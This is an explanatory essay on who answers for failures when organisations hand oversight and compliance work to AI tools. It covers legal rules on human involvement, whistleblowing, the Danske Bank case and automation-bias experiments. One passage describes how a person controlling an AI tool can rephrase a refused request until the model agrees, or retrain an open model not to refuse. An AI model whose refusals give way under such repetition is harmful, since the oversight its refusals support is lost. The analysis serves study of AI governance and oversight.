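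So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. He proposed asking what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. An official is still responsible even if someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top by default, because a minister may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses the people in it.

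Thompson's problem is older than AI, and Königs notes that it arises without autonomous systems. Software makes the problem worse by adding contributors from another company and making it harder to establish which contribution mattered. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after a failure.

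Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, for which different people may be responsible. The company's managers may never have decided that strangers should not see teenagers' locations, which would be a failure of specification. They may have decided it, but whoever configured the tool left it out, which would be a failure of translation. If the tool had the right instruction and did not follow it, the failure was one of compliance, and the supplier would have to explain it. Or the logs may have shown similar errors for months while nobody looked at them, which would be a failure of inspection. An investigator can tell these apart only if people recorded their decisions at the time.

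### The person nearest the machine

When nobody works out how each person contributed to a failure, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

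One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly with instruments they could no longer trust. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her explanation of why the pilots were blamed. Under its certification, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the only possible malfunction left was "the human pilot". The paper applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not have, the hospital blames the nurse for not noticing.

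Oversight staff can easily end up on record as having approved something they didn't have time to read in full. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 300 of a tool's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. If one of them is a 30-page design for a location map, she won't get to a line near the end, but the record will show that she approved it.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives a fairer test of what a reviewer should answer for. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it says that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The reviewer with 96 seconds lacks the information. A reviewer who can read everything but can't stop a release lacks the power. In either case, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the job.

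The person overseeing a machine may still deserve some of the blame when it causes harm. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but her job would make almost anyone's attention drift. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" is a useful reminder to consider the employer's responsibility as well, though it doesn't excuse the employee.

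### Meaningful human control

In a 2018 article on "meaningful human control", Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for preventing a responsibility gap. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second is that its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

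According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The company could test this by giving the tool two copies of the map's design document, identical except that one makes "close friends" the default audience and the other "friends of friends". If the tool clears both, it isn't responding to one of the main reasons for having a review. The company could then change something irrelevant, such as the name of the product team, and check that the result stays the same.

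A system can pass many tests like this and still fail in a broader way. Baum and colleagues cite Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of a self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian and yields at every junction but ignores its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a compliance tool may apply every item on the release form correctly even though the form has no item about new audiences.

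The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should follow, which is a serious omission for oversight. A tool that responded perfectly to the head of product's wish to launch on time would be under the wrong person's control. The reasons an oversight tool follows have to include those of the teenagers and of the people whose job is to check the product team, as well as legal requirements.

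The tracing condition is easy to satisfy on paper. The chief privacy officer's name is on the contract, but she may know nothing about how the tool handles long documents. The supplier's engineers know, but they have no authority over the company's releases. If one person has the authority and another has the understanding, nobody meets the condition. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a related distinction, replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, one about knowledge and one about control. Training the officer would help with the knowledge gap, but fixing the control gap may require giving her a different job.

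### Ways to refuse

An overseer who understands the tool and distrusts its answer still has to act on her doubts. She can refuse to approve the release, which works if the company needs her approval. She can take the matter to her manager's manager or to the board. If they ignore her, she can resign, or go to a regulator or a newspaper. Each step tends to harm her more than the last, and someone who resigns gives up whatever influence she had inside the company.

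Some US lawyers have a duty to report upward. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial markets regulator, to write a rule for lawyers who represent companies before it. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious breach of securities law, or of a similar violation, must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. If the lawyer gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must report to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. She can go straight to the directors if reporting to the executives would be pointless.

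The SEC's rule allows her to disclose confidential information to the commission in some circumstances, such as to prevent a violation that would seriously harm investors, but doesn't require her to. The commission considered requiring lawyers to withdraw and notify it if the board did nothing, but never adopted the idea. The rule usually wouldn't cover a privacy breach like the one in the location map. The reporting duty in the American Bar Association's model rules is broader because it isn't limited to securities law.

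Up-the-ladder reporting creates a record. Once a lawyer has written to the audit committee, its members can't later claim that nobody told them. They become answerable for what they do next, which partly solves Thompson's problem of many hands for that one decision.

### Howard Wilkinson at Danske Bank

Howard Wilkinson ran the trading unit at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In December 2013 he wrote to senior staff in Copenhagen that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. One of its customers was a British partnership that had filed false accounts in Britain's public company register. The accounts showed no sign of the large sums the partnership was moving through the branch.

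Danske's internal auditors visited the branch early in 2014 and confirmed serious problems with its foreign customers. Wilkinson sent further warnings and left the bank that year. The bank did not close the last of these customers' accounts until about the start of 2016. In 2018 the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which Danske had hired to investigate, reported that about €200 billion had flowed through the accounts between 2007 and 2015 and that much of it was suspicious. It also found that the bank had not properly investigated Wilkinson's allegations. The chief executive resigned, and Wilkinson told his story to the Danish and European parliaments. In December 2022 the bank pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

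Software could have done part of Wilkinson's work better than he did. A program could compare every British customer's accounts with the payments through the branch each month. But by the end of 2013 the bank already had a warning, supported by its own auditors' findings, and it still moved slowly. From then on, it mattered that Wilkinson wrote again when little happened, and that years later he could tell two parliaments whom he had warned and when.

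Wilkinson wasn't a compliance officer, and the branch's own controls had failed. People outside the oversight function can therefore act as a check on it, so a company that automates its compliance department still has people who might object.

### Resignations at AI companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

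A resignation shows the public that someone who knew the work from the inside thought the matter serious enough to give up a job. It doesn't prove the accusations that come with it, and outsiders can't easily check them. Robinson's case is closer to oversight, since a language model could largely take over writing safety reports. A company that used one for this would get its reports faster, but it would have one fewer employee who could leave in protest.

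### Whether these people restrain their leaders

Some critics of automation build a general argument on cases like these. A leader who wants to do something unlawful needs other people to carry it out and to look away. Any of them can refuse, or keep a copy of the order. If software does their work, the leader needs fewer people and faces fewer refusals.

Suppose an executive tells the privacy team to approve an obviously illegal feature, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of reporting it outside the team. If 12 reviewers decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 72%. If a tool replaces all but one reviewer, who stays to supervise it, the chance falls to 10%.

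Real reviewers don't decide independently, though. They have the same boss and the same fear of losing their jobs, and they watch what their colleagues do. If all 12 follow a head of department who stays silent, they are hardly better than one. The record of human refusal is also poor in places. Robodebt went ahead despite the lawyers' advice, and many people at Danske's Estonian branch must have seen some of what Wilkinson saw. The argument is stronger for human reviewers as witnesses than as a way to prevent harm. Refusals often fail to prevent it, but someone who refused can later testify, and leaders who anticipate that testimony are more cautious.

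The argument also applies better to deliberate wrongdoing than to honest mistakes. Nobody at the social media company gave an illegal order about the map. For the 15-year-old, a tool that read the document more carefully than a tired reviewer would have been better protection than the reviewer's freedom to resign. So a company could sensibly automate the search for overlooked problems while keeping enough people informed to notice an order they should refuse.

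### Tools that refuse

The main reply is that developers can build refusal into the tool. Anthropic attempts this in the constitution for its Claude models, a document published in January 2026 that describes how they should behave and which Anthropic uses in training. Much like the critics, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many human hands", such as soldiers, officials and employees, and worries that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

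The constitution also describes how to judge whether power is legitimate. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely accepted as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of legal limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections, a free press or other checks still apply to that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy is one of the few things Anthropic rules out in all circumstances.

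An AI model that reliably refused illegal orders would have some advantages over staff. It has no income or career to lose, so managers could not pressure it by threatening either. Every company that used it would have this safeguard, including companies where no employee would dare to object.

But most misconduct that oversight staff deal with is far smaller than a seizure of power. With an executive who wants the map out before the holidays, Claude would have to rely on its general judgement about harm and honesty. Overseers can also do more than refuse. Anthropic allows Claude to raise concerns and decline to take part, but for now wants it to treat reporting to outsiders without permission as essentially ruled out. The company's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowing. These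 reasons are sensible. Under this policy, though, a Claude model in Wilkinson's position could have written to Copenhagen, if the bank had given it a way to do so, but could not have gone to the authorities when Copenhagen did too little.

The more serious objection is that the people under scrutiny may control the tool. The executive who wants the map released can decide which documents and instructions it receives. If it refuses, someone can rephrase the request and try again. A model that refused an improper request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have a 65% chance of agreeing at least once in ten attempts, whereas an employee would remember the earlier requests. The company can also switch to another supplier, or run an open model and train it not to refuse. It can dismiss a human reviewer who objects, but she will still remember what happened and may have legal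 protection.

The same objection applies to Anthropic, which writes the constitution, trains the model and can revise both. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine human oversight by resisting correction or retraining, because training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to keep control of a model, but it means Claude's refusal to help Anthropic misuse power lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to, or as long as its employees would object to a change. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said it trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

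A company that wants its tool's refusals to affect decisions can take control of the tool away from the people the tool checks. The audit committee could own the instructions, approve any change of model, and receive a copy of every refusal and every later attempt at the same request. The head of product could then no longer repeat a refused request ten times without the committee knowing. Somebody on the committee would still have to read the refusals and be willing to stop the release.

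## Which oversight decisions the law reserves for people

The law lets the social media company give control of its tool to the audit committee or leave it with the head of product. The law requires a person for some other decisions, but few statutes reserve a whole oversight task for people. Most legislators have used narrower rules, which give individuals a right not to have a machine alone decide about them, require organisations to appoint competent people to oversee certain systems, or make a named person or body answerable for the result, however the work is done.

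### A right against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own side and to contest the result.

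Much oversight work falls outside Article 22 because it concerns no particular individual. A tool that approved the location map or matched payments to invoices would not be making a decision about a person in the legal sense. The article matters when oversight software acts against someone, for instance by freezing an account.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far the right extends when a person is formally in charge. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy, described the method in broad terms, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency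 would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

This affects anyone who sells risk scores as "decision support", because the law may treat a supplier as the decision-maker if its customers nearly always follow its scores. The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". The court relied on the German judges' description of the market, in which banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score that determines the outcome in 60% of cases is harder to classify.

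Suspending somebody for suspected fraud is also an oversight decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by its French counterpart, CNIL. Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with no human involvement. Drivers can't earn on the platform without an account. A French human rights group had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

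The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states did not include the change. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate the final text (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the original Article 22 remains in force.

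### Britain's looser rules and the test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations fully automate most significant decisions about people. The organisations must tell those affected about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

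Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Act also forbids full automation of significant decisions when the organisation's legal basis is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of several pre-approved purposes that include preventing crime. A bank could not let a fraud-checking tool freeze accounts by itself on this basis, but could if it relied on a legal obligation instead.

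Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
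- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do all this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they miss some people's cases, and having designed the system isn't enough either. The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. It excludes simple rules that a person has fixed in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because the system then doesn't evaluate anyone. The provisions may therefore not cover some rule engines, but they will usually cover statistical scores. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its final guidance as forthcoming.

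The ICO has also compared the test with what employers do when software scores job applicants. Most employers told the regulator that the tools only supported their managers' decisions. But the evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that managers concentrated on high-scoring applicants and rejected low-scoring ones after a glance, or without looking. The rejections were therefore automated decisions, even though people chose the successful applicants in the same hiring round. Alert review in a bank could easily split the same way if analysts study the top of the queue and clear the rest with a click.

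The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that people have a right to human intervention after a decision only if there was no meaningful human involvement before it. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate how much their staff are involved, because meaningful involvement exempts them from all the safeguards for automated decisions. If a manager approves an automated rejection without properly considering it, and the organisation counts this as meaningful involvement, the applicant may never be told that she could have asked for a proper review.

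This makes self-reported figures on automation hard to trust. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of those uses involved automated decisions. Only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. If bank staff behave like the hiring managers, machines settle a larger share of cases than the 2% figure suggests.

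### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not an affected person objects. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

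These duties do not apply yet. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review, it moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the amended *Article 113* sets the date at 2 August 2028.

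Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A compliance tool that evaluates employees' behaviour would normally be covered, but one that reviews product designs or journal entries would not. The credit assessment entry explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Even for listed uses, the Act mainly requires that a capable person be able to step in. Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 doesn't require that person to check each output before it takes effect, so a system could meet the Act's design requirements and still fail the ICO's test of meaningful involvement.

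### A named person or body to answer

Britain's Senior Managers Regime leaves banks largely free to choose their tools. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold executives responsible for what happened below them, and it took effect for banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, provided they show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

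Buying a system from a supplier doesn't remove this duty. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer platform, which a company in the same group had built and tested, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who was TSB's chief information officer during the move, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

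The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it planned no additional rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Senior Managers Regime. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, what level of assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Regulators would probably look for the same test results, samples and records that show whether a privacy officer has been careful.

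The GDPR protects the independence of a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do her job. If the company breaks the law, the company is liable, but she, unlike a senior manager, is not. The company must ask her advice on an impact assessment like the one for the location map, but it may reject that advice. The law therefore ensures that a qualified person gives an independent opinion, but it does not give her the power to stop the release.

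In Britain and the EU, an individual external auditor must sign the audit report on a company's accounts, even when a firm carried out the audit. Software therefore can't sign the report, even if it examined every journal entry.

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* case of 1996 established that directors have a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings problems to their attention, or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas, in a case about how McDonald's former head of human resources handled sexual harassment. The duty is hard to enforce because the people suing have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Regulators can impose more direct requirements on a single company. For example, a US Federal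 Trade Commission order required Meta's chief executive to certify compliance with the company's privacy programme.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most capable AI models to have an independent audit every year, giving this oversight role to an outside body instead of an executive. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

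### A bank whose tool closes alerts

Suppose a bank with customers in London and Frankfurt and a parent company in Delaware lets a language model close suspicious-activity alerts on its own. The model closes an alert about a man who is laundering money for human traffickers, and the bank serves him for another year.

Article 22 and the British provisions that replaced it offer little help here, because the tool's decision was about the launderer and left him no worse off. The traffickers' victims have no claim because the tool made no decision about them. If the tool had frozen an innocent café owner's account, she could have demanded that a person review her case. In the EU, the bank would also have needed to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions, such as a law authorising automated fraud monitoring.

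The right against automated decisions therefore protects people from false alarms but does almost nothing about misses. A bank that considered only this right might have staff review every freeze but let the tool close any number of alerts without human review.

The AI Act's rules on overseers probably won't cover the tool even after December 2027, because Annex III doesn't list a bank's money-laundering checks. From July 2027, another EU law, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will allow banks to automate decisions but require meaningful human intervention when they refuse or drop a customer, or change how closely they check one. Closing an alert isn't one of those decisions, but relaxing the checks on the man afterwards would be.

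The rules on who answers for a failure are more useful here. In Britain, prosecutors would most likely charge the bank itself. NatWest admitted failing to monitor a gold dealer that had deposited hundreds of millions of pounds in cash. The bank's automated system had recorded some of the cash as cheques, which carry a lower risk. A court fined NatWest £264.8 million in 2021, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

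Regulators could also pursue the senior manager responsible for money-laundering controls. Her defence would depend on how she had tested the tool and recorded its mistakes. Prosecutors would find it harder to convict anyone of failing to report a suspicion, because the offence requires that a person knew of or suspected money laundering, or had reasonable grounds to, and nobody at the bank had seen the alert.

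In 2020 the US agency FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's chief operational risk officer, $450,000 over alerts that nobody reviewed. The bank had limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, partly because it had too few staff to handle more, and subordinates had warned him about the limit. He had kept a system that he knew would let suspicious payments through, though he hadn't closed any particular alert.

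The Delaware directors would be fairly safe from liability. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious activity. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the directors because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed. Directors who approved the alert tool and read regular reports on it could make the same argument. They would risk liability if those reports showed the tool closing genuine cases and they knowingly did nothing. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the traffickers' victims.

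### Protection or a signature

Critics argue that such duties often produce little more than a signature. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations create an illusion of human control when they make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The policy researcher Ben Green adds that requiring human oversight can make flawed tools look legitimate. The ICO's hiring evidence supports these critics, since every employer could point to a manager's click as evidence of human oversight.

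The closest thing to a test of whether signatures help comes from auditing. Britain began requiring lead auditors to sign in their own names for financial years starting from April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audit quality then improved on several measures, and that fees rose. The United States has required firms to name the lead partner on a public form since 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found no clear improvement from that change. Signing may make auditors more careful than being named on a form does, but the British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to take more care.

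Named accountability is meant to change behaviour before anything goes wrong. A manager who could lose her career over a tool's failures is more likely to ask how often it fails. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, nearly all the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers Regime had improved behaviour, though few firms would tell their regulator that it hadn't. The Abarca fine is better evidence of what the regime can do, because the regulator examined what Abarca had asked his supplier and found it inadequate. A signature protects people when someone later checks the work behind it, but without that check the organisation can meet the duty by paying someone to sign.

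### When the law should remove the human

Some lawyers think the law should sometimes keep people out of a decision. Aviation rules already do this in one situation. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the aircraft's automatic warning to climb. Pilots still fly the plane, but international rules now require them to follow the collision warning even when a controller instructs otherwise.

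Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applies similar reasoning to decisions about individuals in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that lawmakers should first say why they want a person involved. The purpose might be to correct errors, to treat people with dignity, to slow the process down or to take the blame, and each purpose requires a different job. If the purpose is to correct errors, evidence that the person adds more errors than they remove is a reason to take them out. Most of the bail judges who overrode their city's tool added more errors than they removed.

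British law now lets organisations choose openly between human and automated decisions. The ICO tells employers either to give every applicant meaningful human involvement or to automate the decision and apply the safeguards. An applicant may well be better off with an automated rejection she can contest than with one a manager carelessly approves, provided she learns about the decision, understands it well enough to object and has time to do so. Employers who automate would also have to overcome public unease, since 91% of UK adults in a government survey cited by the ICO were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

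The safeguards don't work when a bank closes an alert about a money launderer, because he won't complain and his victims don't know the alert existed. Legislators who let banks remove the analyst from such decisions need another way to detect mistakes. They could require people outside the department that runs the tool to review a random sample of closed alerts and report the error rate to the regulator.

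## Human sign-off on automated decisions

An organisation that doesn't want a tool to decide alone usually has the tool do the reading and a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, each harder than the one before: taking over when the system breaks down, catching its bad outputs, and working with the system to do better than either would alone. Sign-off requires at least the second, but a person can approve decisions for years without catching the bad outputs.

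### A day in the queue

Suppose a bank's language model investigates money-laundering alerts and proposes to close or escalate each one. An analyst has to approve 120 proposals in a seven-hour day, which gives her three and a half minutes for each. Checking one against the account history and the customer's documents takes ten minutes, so she could check 42 if she approved the other 78 unread.

She also has to guess which 42 to check. When junior colleagues wrote the case notes, she knew to look where a sentence was vague or an attachment was missing. *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* (Farrell, 2026) argues that accounting firms are losing this cue because AI output "looks excellent everywhere", including where it is wrong.

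An analyst signing off on a model's decision often doesn't have the evidence in front of her. For example, the model may attribute a café owner's four large deposits to a street festival. If the file includes the festival's permit, the analyst can confirm this in a minute. If it includes only the model's explanation, she has to accept it or redo the investigation.

Errors are also rare. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, about six of the day's 120 proposals are wrong, and an analyst who has found none for a few weeks starts to feel that checking is pointless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search bags. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Reading case notes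 is a different task, but the analyst has the same reason to stop expecting errors.

Her employer's rules can further discourage her from overriding the tool. Approving a proposal takes one click, but overriding it might take a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline requires both. If these steps take the analyst 20 minutes and the bank counts the cases she clears, one override lowers her count by almost six cases. The rule therefore deters sound overrides as well as careless ones. Like a bail judge, she may also have less to fear from a mistake that the tool recommended than from a wrong override, for which she alone would be blamed.

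European regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Some organisations might respond by telling analysts to override, for example, 10% of proposals. But if the tool is right 95% of the time, at least half of those overrides would be wrong.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check grades that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to student answers. Each group had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. Some chose the tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which made the work more pleasant but directed their attention to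 answers the AI had probably graded correctly. The researchers studied how the experts approached the task, but not how many errors they caught.

### When a second look adds errors

Even when a tool is good, human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a bank's tool gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of those errors, or 15, and leaves 35. She also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 errors. The bank ends up with 54 errors, four more than it would have had without the review.

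When sound decisions outnumber errors by 19 to one, even a small rate of wrong overrides can cancel out a reviewer's corrections. If she wrongly overrides 2% of the sound decisions, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors to correct more decisions than she spoils.

The table applies the same reviewer to three tools.

| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Sound decisions she overturns | Errors left |
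|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The reviewer is a great help with the worst tool, but with the best tool, even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm if she overturned 2% of the sound decisions. An organisation that introduced sign-off when its tool was poor therefore has to measure the effect of sign-off again when the tool improves.

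The count gives every error equal weight. The bank might accept 19 unnecessary file checks to catch 15 launderers, but perhaps not if 19 innocent customers lost their accounts.

Experiments suggest that this problem is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Organisations usually buy a tool for work it does better or faster than their staff, so the AI is probably the better of the two in many sign-off jobs.

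### Experiments with people who check

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the system raised no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how common the second error can be among professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

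Doctors show the same weakness with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half the doctors received advice containing deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who saw advice without errors. The trial was small and used an older model.

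In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiment *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 people recruited online estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but did worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't tell when the score or their own predictions were accurate. They were also more likely to raise their estimates in response to the score for black defendants than for white ones.

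A 2021 experiment with 2,140 participants tested how risk scores affect decisions in which prediction is only one part. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score made people give more weight to risk. This shift increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced the aid granted by 8.3% in the loan cases. So a score can make predictions more accurate and still change how people weigh risk against other goals, because they pay more attention to whatever the score measures. A privacy reviewer who sees a legal-risk score for every feature might likewise think less about the benefit to users, which has no score.

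Those participants were members of the public who had no career at stake and knew that nobody would go to jail. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also tested real officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In their three experiments in the Netherlands, people received a prediction about teachers and decided whose contract a school should not renew. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group.

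Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this "selective adherence". It is a serious problem for oversight because a reviewer who overrides a tool when it flags people like herself, but accepts its flags on minorities, adds discrimination even if the tool is fair. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert. If they are right, awareness can help, though nobody knows how long the benefit lasts once a scandal leaves the news.

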